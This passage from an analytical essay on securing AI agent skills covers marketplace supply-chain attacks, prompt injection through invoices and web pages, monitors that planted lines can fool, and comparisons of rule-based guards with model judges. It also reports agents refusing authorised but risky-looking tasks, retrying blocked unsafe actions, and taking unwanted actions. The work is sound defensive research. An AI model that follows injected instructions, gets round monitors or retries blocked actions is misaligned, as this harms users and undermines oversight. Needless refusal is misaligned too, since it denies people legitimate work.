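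Bhardwaj states that two confined skills remain confined when combined, but leaves the security of combinations to future work. These positions are compatible because the pair needs no access beyond the two declarations combined, but those declarations together allow both reading and sending, which neither allows alone. Metere goes further and claims to have eliminated leakage between skills because one skill cannot borrow another's permissions. The claim holds for permissions, but data can still pass from one skill to another through the model's context.

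*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states this as a theorem. It describes each skill by the set of sequences in which the skill could use its capabilities. A skill that can only read has one sequence, and so does a skill that can only send. Together they have four: read, send, read then send, and send then read. If the only forbidden sequence is "read then send", each skill is safe alone but the pair is not. Any combination that contains an unsafe skill is also unsafe, because it includes every sequence of that skill.

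*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this might occur on ClawHub. It lists ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of the 1,520 skills analysed, 869 appeared to contain such a combination on their own, as the invoice skill would. A pattern-based scanner flagged 22.25 per cent of the 211,575 possible pairs among the other 651.

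After a human reviewer checked a sample of 200 flags, the researchers estimated that only 18.2 per cent were real risks, with a plausible range of 11 to 27 per cent. Under some further assumptions, this implies that about 4 per cent of the pairs are risky. A user who chose 20 such skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky.

A risky pair of skills does not always lead to harm. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a script, and varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. The explicit request affected compliance much more than the installed skills did.

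Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested what happens when one skill's output influences the use of another. They built three sets of cases in a simulated environment:

- One skill found a target, such as a file, and another could act on it. Harm occurred in up to 33.6 per cent of trials, compared with almost none when the agent used either skill alone.
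- One skill gave a favourable security assessment of something harmful. Attacks succeeded more than 96.5 per cent of the time with four of the five models tested.
- One skill supplied comments like those in an audit report, which the agent could mistake for approval. The share of risky requests approved rose from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent.

Xie and colleagues designed these cases to be dangerous, so the rates don't show how often such situations arise. But together with Wang and colleagues' results, the rates suggest that the danger comes mainly from information passing between skills rather than from having both installed. Information flow control can address part of this, since a secrecy label would follow the salaries from one skill to the next. A misleading security assessment contains no secrets, so the agent's software would have to label it untrusted and prevent the agent from relying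 on it to justify an installation.

A check at installation could also help. SkillFortify currently checks each skill separately against the user's limits on access. The formula it uses to choose what to install already excludes known conflicts, so it could exclude dangerous pairs of skills in the same way. But a strict ban on combining file reading with network access would also block the invoice skill.

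### The value of a narrow guarantee

Despite these limits, supporters can argue that the guarantee removes a whole class of attacks, as Metere does for scripts that secretly do more than their manifest declares. If the analysis is sound, such a script fails the check before it runs, so an attacker would have to declare the access. Koi's audit found a weather skill that stole the agent's secrets. Under such a check, that skill would have had to request access to the file that holds them, and a careful user might wonder why a weather tool needed it.

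This is a good argument where the analysis is sound and the declarations are specific. It applies less well to the attacks of early 2026. ClawHavoc's skills contained instructions for users to install the malware themselves, so a proof about the skills' scripts would not have stopped them. Many honest authors would also have to correct their manifests first, since Wu and colleagues found a mismatch between description and behaviour in 80 per cent of the skills they examined.

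The effort needed to produce better proofs is falling quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest parts of verification and make it accessible to non-experts. Galois sells verification services, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the proofs for the 123 libraries support it.

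Proofs that take less effort could close several of the gaps in the skill tools. Developers could replace text patterns with a proper analyser and prove that it misses no operation in a restricted version of Python. They could also prove more specific properties, such as that a script sends data only to the bank and only from files in `march/`.

Even when proofs cost less, someone still has to decide which properties to prove. One of the Anthropic proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Nearly everyone wants that property, so it needs little discussion. But before anyone can prove that the skill pays only the suppliers of the bookkeeper's firm, someone at the firm has to list the suppliers' accounts, because only the firm knows which ones they are.

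A decisive test of these tools would use several thousand real skills, collected after the developers had stopped changing their rules. It would have four parts:

1. Run every skill that passes in a sandbox that records its file access, network connections and programs. A single run that exceeds the declared access would disprove the guarantee as users understand it.
2. Count how many honest skills pass without declaring access to nearly everything.
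3. Give the rules to skilled attackers and ask them to write malicious skills that pass. Record separately those that hide their access and those that openly declare it.
4. Install the skills in groups, give agents ordinary work, and compare the harm with that in a system that has no proofs but uses a sandbox to enforce each manifest.

The fourth part matters most for deciding whether to pay for verification. A sandbox that enforces the manifest also keeps a skill within its declared access, without needing a prediction of what the skill will do. If the sandbox prevented as much harm as a proof, the proof's main advantage would be finding the problem before installation rather than while the bookkeeper is working.

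## Whether the skill that was checked is the skill that runs

Marketplace scans and formal proofs both cover a skill only as it was when it was checked. The agent may use it months later, after someone has updated the folder or rewritten a web page that the skill links to. Defenders of runtime checks argue that attackers can easily make such changes, so a verdict at installation is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Supporters of screening reply that software distributors normally handle this by recording exactly which version a reviewer approved and refusing to run any other. This works only if the agent's software enforces the record and the reviewed folder contains everything the agent will follow.

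### Disclosures in 2026

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill that offered to build web pages using a Google design tool. AIR got the skill into a marketplace with about 36,000 GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks and often serve as a sign of quality, and promoted it with an Instagram advert. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanners AIR tried, from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh, all rated the skill safe. Its folder contained nothing malicious, but the skill relied on an outside page that AIR later changed. The new version of the page only made the agent send AIR its user's email address, and AIR used these emails to estimate that it had reached about 26,000 agents.

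Nobody has confirmed AIR's figure. AIR was launching a managed marketplace at the time, and by September it had raised $50 million to sell a product that vets skills, plugins and MCP servers, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. The method is better supported than the figure. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the skill's public traces on GitHub and found the file still online three months after AIR's report.

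Zenity, which also sells security for agents, reported real attacks in August. The attackers had copied genuine skills on skills.sh under similar names and left the copies clean while installations accumulated. They then added instructions to steal passwords and cloud credentials. One family of copies reached more than 1.7 million installations, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Zenity stresses that this figure counts downloads, not victims, and it doesn't show how many agents ran the malicious version. Outsiders could also inflate installation counts on a prominent skill marketplace, according to research by the security company Orca summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026).

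Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but copies already on users' machines stayed there until the users deleted them. Detection can take much longer than removal. Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went unnoticed for several months, passed 250,000 installations and became one of the 150 most popular skills in its registry.

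On 17 September AIR disclosed a flaw in the safeguard against such substitutions. Coding agents can install plugins, which are packages that may bundle skills with other add-ons, and a marketplace can tie each plugin to one reviewed version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that four agents requested the reviewed version but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the review. AIR had told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

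| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, but the release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and the public list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix, and Digital Matters found no sign of one |
| Gemini CLI | Google plans no fix because it is retiring the product for most users |

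The two fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR estimates that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, which doesn't mean they were attacked. An attacker would also have needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR had already reported the hijacking of 925 skills, in use on 134,000 agents, through their repositories. All of these figures come only from AIR.

Attackers often don't need to exploit a flaw, because the software is designed to fetch the newest version. On the marketplace Orca Security studied, the update command updated every installed skill at once, and users could not review the changes or keep an old version. The marketplace scanned a skill when its author first submitted it and again only after it became popular. Red Hat (2026) describes a similar weakness in Claude Code plug-ins, where reinstalling one fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment.

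### Fixing the version that was approved

The remedies start with the cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint that SkillFortify's lockfile records for each skill. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, a different file has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching it by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a match on purpose. To cover a folder, software hashes each file, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. If someone changed the bank's address in the invoice skill's script, both the script's hash and the list's hash would change. A match proves that two copies are identical, but not who made them or whether they are safe.

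Pinning uses the hash to restrict an agent to one version. The marketplace or the firm records the hash of the version that a reviewer approved. The installer recalculates the hash of whatever it downloads and stops if the two differ. The agents in AIR's disclosure used the pin to request a version but did not compare the hashes after downloading, so the pin did not guarantee that the code they received was the approved version.

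Pinning a version also delays fixes, because the firm keeps the flawed version until someone reviews the new one. A firm with 20 skills that each change once a month would have 240 reviews a year. Reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* needed 15 to 30 minutes for each review, and at that rate 240 reviews would take 60 to 120 hours. Most small firms would rather have a marketplace do these reviews.

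A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher holds a secret private key and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. NVIDIA signs the skills that it publishes for its own software, in what it calls a public experiment. The process runs as follows:

1. An NVIDIA product team writes the skill, and NVIDIA scans it with SkillSpector.
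2. NVIDIA adds a skill card, a file that names the owner, licence, dependencies and known risks.
3. NVIDIA signs the folder. The signature sits in its own file and covers every other file and subfolder.
4. The user downloads the skill, together with NVIDIA's root certificate, which is the starting point for deciding which public keys to trust.
5. A free verification program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed ones, and checks that the signing key traces back to the root certificate.

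If the last step succeeds, the user knows that the signed files came from someone with a key NVIDIA had certified, and that nobody has altered them since. The user has to get the certificate from a source they trust, because an attacker who supplied both the skill and the certificate could make any folder pass. NVIDIA's example command also makes the verifier ignore unsigned files, so a file added after signing would not cause a failure. A stricter check would reject any file the signature does not cover.

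The signature proves only a skill's origin. NVIDIA's evidence about behaviour comes from the scan and any human review, which can be wrong even about an unchanged skill, and the skill card is the publisher's own description. A criminal can validly sign a malicious skill with their own key. The copies that Zenity found could have had valid signatures before and after they turned malicious. A rule that accepted only the original publisher's key would have rejected them from the start, but it would not help against a publisher who turns dishonest or loses control of the key. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so a careful user needs a pin as well.

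A transparency log makes it harder to misuse a signing key in secret. The log is a public list of signed releases. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The installer accepts a release only with proof that it is on the list. The log combines its entries' hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash covers the whole list. A proof that one entry is among *n* therefore needs only about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a log of a million releases. If a thief steals a publisher's key and signs a special version of the invoice skill for one victim, the victim's installer will refuse it unless the thief also adds it to the public list. The publisher can then notice a release it never made, but only if someone is checking the list. NVIDIA does not describe a log for its skills.

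All of these checks can succeed at installation and still miss a later change on the user's disk. Zenity found a skill that uninstalled Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and took its place without telling the user. To catch this, the agent's software can recalculate the hashes every time it loads a skill, as Metere's design does for its proof files at startup. The approved hashes must be stored where the agent cannot write. The software must also load the same copy it checked, or someone could replace the files between the check and the use. Together, these steps prove that the files entering the model's context are the approved ones.

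### Instructions outside the folder

If a skill tells the agent to follow the instructions on a web page, the skill's folder contains the page's address but not its content, so the hash stays the same when the page changes. AIR's test skill would have passed every check described so far, including one repeated at load time.

Many skills depend on material outside their folders. PromptArmor, another security vendor, reports that about half of the skills it examined include external packages or web addresses, and 133,074 import an external package. Most of these links are probably harmless, but a link can become harmful without anyone attacking the skill. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that web addresses skill developers included only as examples now lead to fraudulent sites. Manifold Security, which found the redirects,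 says they are disguised so that only some visitors reach the scam.

Skill authors can avoid much of the problem by copying the instructions into the skill's folder and pinning each package by its hash. Where a page has to stay live, a marketplace could fetch it again at intervals, but a server can send one page to a scanner and another to an agent. Zenity offers a free service that runs a skill in a sandbox with fake credentials and records what the agent does. This can expose instructions that a scan of the folder would miss, but as with any check before installation, someone can rewrite the page afterward. Only a protection that operates while the agent works, such as a sandbox that limits network access or a label that marks fetched text as untrusted, applies to the page the agent actually reads.

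Tool descriptions raise the same difficulty because they come from the MCP server, not the skill's folder, and the server's owner can rewrite them at any time. A 2025 proposal called ETDI stores the hash of each approved tool definition and requires new approval if the definition changes. This confirms that the description is the approved one, but the owner can still replace the program behind the tool without changing the description.

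### Calls that change meaning while they wait

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found this problem in ordinary software releases with no attacker involved. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates a code repository. If a call gives only a name, version 1.4 of the server creates a private repository, but version 1.3 creates a public one. Suppose the model proposes such a call while version 1.4 is running and a person approves it an hour later. If the operator has gone back to version 1.3 in the meantime, the approved call creates a public repository. A policy that checks the call's arguments would not catch this, because the arguments have not changed.

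Kim and Kang confirmed the reversal with the real releases, using a recorder in place of GitHub. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with an artificial tool whose default setting changed while calls waited for permission. All 12 waiting calls had the new effect. Two releases of another product, DBHub, described a tool identically, so a hash of the description would have matched, but one release changed a database that was supposed to be read-only and the other rejected the change.

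Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the software that gave it its meaning:

1. When the model proposes a call, the agent's software stores the call, the tool descriptions the model received and the identity of the server version behind them.
2. It may also record one approved successor, a version that could take over if the original goes out of service.
3. When the call is due to run, a gateway sends it to the original version if that is still available. It uses the successor only after the original has fully retired.
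4. A last check confirms the identity of the program immediately before the action takes effect. If no recorded version is available, the call stops, and the model has to propose it again.

Let *A*₀ be the set of versions recorded at the start and *A*(*t*) the set still allowed at time *t*. The rule is that for any later time *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁,

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) ⊆ *A*₀.

The operator can withdraw a version from a waiting call but can never add one.

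A successor qualifies only if it would treat this particular call acceptably. An analyser reads the successor's source code and produces a set *S* of security-relevant effects that the call might have. If *C* is the set of effects that the approval permits, the successor has to satisfy

actual effects ⊆ *S* ⊆ *C*.

Software checks that *S* lies within *C*, but the assumption that *S* includes every actual effect rests on people's review of the analyser's rules for that tool.

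Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies, using version 1.3 as the replacement for a retired version 1.4. They made three calls that explicitly requested a private repository and three that omitted the setting.

| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls without the setting completed | Repositories made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
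| Accept the replacement for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Strict pinning to the original version was just as safe as the more elaborate system, but the elaborate system spared three harmless calls a second approval. That matters to a company with thousands of calls waiting, but hardly to the bookkeeper. An easier precaution is to write out every setting that affects security, since calls explicitly set to private stayed private under both versions. This would not have helped with DBHub, because the difference was in the server's code.

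The design also needs a reviewed set of rules for each tool. Kim and Kang wrote four such sets, which handled 29 of 32 official releases automatically and referred the other three to a person. On a single machine, the checks added less than a millisecond. With 32 simultaneous requests across several machines, the system handled 62.7 per cent as much work as an unprotected one. Calls stop if the shared record of versions is unavailable. The guarantee assumes that the operator can authenticate which program is running, so it suits a company's own servers better than servers run by someone else. The system also preserves the meaning of harmful calls, so if the grey line in the invoice misleads the model into proposing a fraudulent payment, the bank will receive exactly that payment.

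### What would show that marketplace checks suffice

The 2026 disclosures show that skills can change after approval and that some criminals exploit this, but not how often it happens. The largest numbers come from companies that sell protection against it. A better study would take a random sample of skills on the day a marketplace approves them and follow them for a year on consenting users' machines. Each time an agent loaded a skill, the researchers would record the hash of the skill's folder and keep a copy of every page, package and tool description that the agent fetched. They could then count the skills that turned harmful and measure how long the marketplace took to respond.

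The sample would have to be large. If none of *n* skills turns harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16 per cent of the skills in their survey as malicious. To show that skills turn harmful after approval at a lower rate than that, researchers would have to follow about 1,900 skills and find none that did. They would also need to include enough popular skills, because a bad update to one of those reaches the most people.

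A low rate would show only that few attackers currently try this. An independent team should therefore also take over the repositories and linked pages of some test skills and, once the skills are approved, try to get altered instructions into each major agent. The case for relying on marketplace checks alone would be strong if the agents refused every altered version and organisations that used only those checks suffered no more harm than similar ones that also used runtime checks.

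Marketplaces could make that result more likely by approving only skills that keep all their instructions in the folder and pin every package. The invoice skill could meet this standard, but the review could not cover the invoices themselves, because they arrive every month after it is over.

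## Whether fixed rules can separate harmful actions from ordinary ones

Advocates of fixed rules would have ordinary code check each payment when the agent proposes it. They argue that seriously damaging actions, such as deleting records or moving money, are few and easy to name. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) favours such rules but accepts that they help only where code can determine from the system's current state whether an action breaks the policy.

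Advocates of model judges reply that the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of the tool `send_money`, which an agent needs when its user asks it to refund someone. The same call is theft when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox. Always allowing the call would permit the theft, while always forbidding it would block the refund.

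If advocates of rules are right, a few general rules should catch most attacks and rarely trigger on ordinary work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded agent runs.

### Approval before action

Their rules are temporal, which means that they concern the order or timing of events. One of them requires an approval before every destructive action:

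□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

The square means "at every moment", ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", the arrow means "only if", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". The other four rules have the same form and cover switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

Software first turns tool calls into events by looking for words in the tool's name. For example, a call to a tool with "delete" in its name is treated as a destructive action, and a call to one with "confirm" in its name is treated as an approval. Calls that only read data produce no event. MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, then checks the list of events against the rules.

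| Recorded run | Events, in order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 395 | Approval, destructive action | Pass |
| Chain 0 | Data sent out | Violation |

Chain 395 contains four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two only read, so MonPoly receives an approval followed by a deletion and reports no violation. In chain 0, nothing comes before the call that sends data, so MonPoly reports a violation.

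Both chains come from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine several harmless-looking calls, so the one that passed is a missed attack. MonPoly accepted a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval, without evidence that a person had agreed.

The five rules caught 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8 per cent). On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, they caught 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent). In about half of those successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. But the rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). Kekatos and colleagues consider that rate acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions. Tether, which also tracks where data has gone, blocked 2 to 5 per cent of harmless runs on other benchmarks.

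The average hides large differences between kinds of work:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

A banking agent's job is to move money, so the rules flag nearly everything it does. A successful attack is only about 1.2 times as likely as a harmless run to be flagged, which makes the flags almost useless. Travel tasks involve few payments or messages to outsiders, so the rules rarely flag anything and miss most attacks.

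### What the records leave out

Kekatos and colleagues blame the recordings more than the rules. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything later. The condition "approved earlier" therefore always fails, and the rule flags every deletion, giving the same verdicts as a list of keywords would. The recordings also lack clock times, so the researchers could not use them to test rules with time limits, such as one that accepts consent for only 24 hours.

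Approvals do appear when the benchmark allows for them. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose written policy requires confirmation, users gave explicit permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs. In STAC, users gave explicit permission before the harmful step in 3 of 483. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

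The 29.3 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much an approval rule would disrupt real use. A live agent could ask the user and continue once the user approves, so a false alarm might add a question without making the task fail. In banking, though, the user would face a question in about four tasks out of five. The 70.1 per cent is also uncertain, because a careless user would approve some attacks.

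No agent ran during the study, so the study also doesn't show what an agent would do after a rule stopped it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist many of the attacks that worked on it. But the basic pattern isn't specific to GPT-4o. Across AgentDojo's recordings of 22 models, the rules caught between 48 and 92 per cent of successful attacks and flagged between 17 and 35 per cent of harmless runs.

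### Where the payee came from

A more specific rule can use facts in the recordings. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the first run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number also appears in the past transactions. In the second, the recipient's account number appears only in an attacker's email. A rule that permits transfers only to accounts in the past transactions allows the first payment and flags the second.

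On its own, the general rule about moving money flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs and caught 79.2 per cent of successful attacks. The payee rule flagged 6 of the 25 and caught 70.0 per cent. The payee rule strikes a better balance, though flagging about a quarter of harmless runs is still a lot.

The rule is only as reliable as its record of where the account number came from. In the first version, the monitor treated any text formatted like a bank record as a real one. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line in that format, naming the attacker's account, to 403 runs that the rule had flagged. In 94 per cent of them, the rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee, and this did not require fooling the agent's model.

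The repaired rule accepts an account number only from the reply to a lookup that the agent actually made, and none of the planted lines worked against it. On clean recordings, it caught the same attacks and flagged the same harmless runs as the original, so a benchmark without an attacker who targets the monitor would have scored the two versions equally.

With this rule, the bookkeeper's agent would look up the firm's past payments, find Hartley Paper's account and pay it. Marsh Consulting's account appears only in the grey line, so the rule would stop the theft without anyone writing a supplier list. It would also block the first payment to every new supplier until the bookkeeper confirmed it.

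An attacker could still get into the transaction records without tampering with them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS* that someone who sends the victim an unsolicited payment then appears in the history as a known counterparty. A penny would be enough, and a genuine lookup would return the attacker's account. The firm could count only accounts it has paid before as known counterparties, and require confirmation for any it has not paid recently.

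### The same rule with a live agent

Yu and colleagues applied a similar rule to a working agent that used Gemma 4, Google's small open model, to choose its actions. In banking tasks, the agent could send money only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. In other tasks, it could generally write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named.

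| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary tasks completed, no rules | With rules | Attacks that succeeded, no rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

Slack users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted. To do this, the agent has to follow a link it found in a message, which is also what an injection would try to make it do. Yu and colleagues conclude that such rules interfere little with ordinary work when the user names the target, but a great deal when the agent's job is to act on what it reads. This explanation fits their results well, but they proposed it after seeing those results, and nobody has yet used it to predict how much the rules would interfere with a new kind of work.

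One banking task closely resembles the bookkeeper's. The user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. The rule refuses both the real payment and the attacker's. For the same reason, CaMeL's policies fail to distinguish real account numbers from planted ones. These policies cut the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half.

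Despite the zero for banking, in 8 of 288 attacks the agent responded to the injection by sending money to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark did not count these as successes because the attacker gained nothing, but the user still lost the money.

### Who writes the rules

Organisations already have policies written in ordinary prose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that software should translate these into formal rules and enforce them outside the model, but acknowledges that nobody can yet do this reliably. One easy case is an example in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), in which a car assistant must close any window more than 20 per cent open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model converts this policy into a lookup, a comparison and an action. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent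 open, the assistant must close the first two.

Yu and colleagues measured how often such translations go wrong. They gave a model the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify each customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past that step.

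Ordinary code can find faults of this kind by comparing each rule with the list of tools. Such code repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the draft rules for the airline and 13 per cent of those for the shop. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not work.

A rule can also be enforced reliably but misstate the policy. One telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that prohibited requesting payment when a bill was overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed the mistake, because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A clause that the model overlooks is harder to notice, because a missing rule refuses nothing. The model drew rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026)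 cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and its remedy includes test cases from people who did not write the rules.

Good translations can help the agent as well as restrain it. With the airline's rules in force, the share of booking changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and task completion rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant for single attempts, but it was for success on two, three or four attempts in a row. A forbidden change fails the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. For the shop, task completion did not change significantly. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which enforces policies written in Lean, had a similar result on the same family of tasks. Agents completed 72.7 per cent without the guard and 70.9 per cent with it, a difference that could be chance. When the guard refused calls without explaining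 why, completion fell to 68.9 per cent, a drop that was probably not due to chance.

To address the objection about context, Sapien, like Progent, has a model write a policy for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay only an amount from the list.

With four recent models, agents restricted by Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and worked out which attacks Sapien's policies would still permit. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of 949 attacks, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for a simple list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misuse tools the task needs, the policies ruled out 62 to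 85 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks were in the wording of a message or file, which a rule in code cannot assess.

The drafted policies fail because their author has to guess what the data will look like. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Another restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who would receive the money. Writing a policy also took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, often longer than the task itself.

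For the bookkeeper, a drafted policy could limit the agent to one payment per invoice, for the invoiced amount. But it could not supply the right account number, because the request to pay the month's invoices doesn't contain one.

### Guards against outdated information

A rule can be too strict because it checks for any change when only some changes matter. Suppose an approved payment is waiting to run. A colleague might add a note to the supplier's record, which is harmless, or mark the supplier's bank account as compromised, which should stop the payment.

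Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three guards for such situations. They used a real database and sixteen administrative operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access, and changed the data just before each action ran. All three guards stopped every action whose stated safety conditions no longer held. They differed on 1,600 harmless changes and on five hazards that the stated conditions did not mention:

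| The guard blocks an action if | Safe actions blocked | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The record it concerns has changed | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The 80 per cent comes from the test's design, in which four out of five harmless changes touched the record concerned. A firm's own rate would depend on how often people edit its records. In other settings too, a guard that checks the exact condition should interrupt no safe work, but someone has to think of every condition. In one hazardous case, another job started using a file after the agent had planned to delete it. The guard allowed the deletion because the conditions covered only the file's own record.

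The second guard, which compares version numbers, also depends on where its information comes from. When it took the expected number from the model, it allowed unsafe changes in 4.9 per cent of decisions, because some models supplied a number they had not been given. The guard allowed no unsafe changes when the surrounding software stored the number instead.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often models retried an unsafe action after a block. Models retried it 48.2 per cent of the time when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6 per cent when they received the condition that had failed and its current value.

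### A test that would settle the dispute

The few live comparisons between rules and judges are too small to show which works better. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in task success between their rules and a strong model judge. Runs with the judge completed 47.2 per cent of tasks and took 74 per cent longer than runs with the rules. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a gate based on an editable tree of policies with a model judge, using the same agent, tasks and attacks. No attack succeeded against either. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the gate and 57 with the judge, a difference that could be due to chance.

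Neither comparison focused on the cases in dispute, where context decides whether an action is allowed. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) built such cases by writing several versions of the same task, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is not. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5 per cent of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7 per cent of the authorised tasks that looked risky. These figures describe an agent's own caution, not a separate judge's, but they show that models can react to appearances as crude rules do.

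A fair test would run one agent on such matched tasks under five arrangements: no guard, fixed rules, rules drafted for each task, a model judge, and fixed rules with a model judge for cases the rules don't decide. The test would include messaging tasks, where fixed rules did worst, and a user who can answer questions. People who have not seen the attacks would write the policies, and attackers would then study each arrangement before trying to defeat it.

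The main measure would be the share of tasks that the agent completes without a harmful action. The researchers should also report every harmful action that ran, including payments to the wrong person that gain the attacker nothing, and how many questions the user had to answer. They would need about 200 tasks for each arrangement to reliably detect a difference between 80 and 90 per cent, and about 700 to detect one between 85 and 90 per cent. Running the same tasks under every arrangement could reduce those numbers.

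The objection about context would hold if the judge let the agent complete clearly more of the authorised tasks that look risky, without allowing more unauthorised actions. If fixed rules did as well, the judge would add only delay and expense. Yu and colleagues' results suggest the answer will differ between paying suppliers and answering messages, so the test should include enough tasks of each kind to compare the guards separately.

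## Whether the boundaries hold in use

A rule that refuses payments to unlisted accounts gives the same verdict every time it runs. Sceptics doubt that it always runs, that people pay attention when it asks them to decide, and that a capable agent will stay where the rule applies. One review covered 59 papers and 21 commercial systems. It concluded that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact, according to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

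Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from the companies that build agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that models that keep working at hard problems have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI tried such a model internally, saw failures that its tests had not captured, and paused access.

The remedy for a failed boundary depends on whether nobody applied the rule, a person approved the action without checking it, the agent had more access than anyone intended, or the agent broke through the isolation.

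### Rules that never take effect

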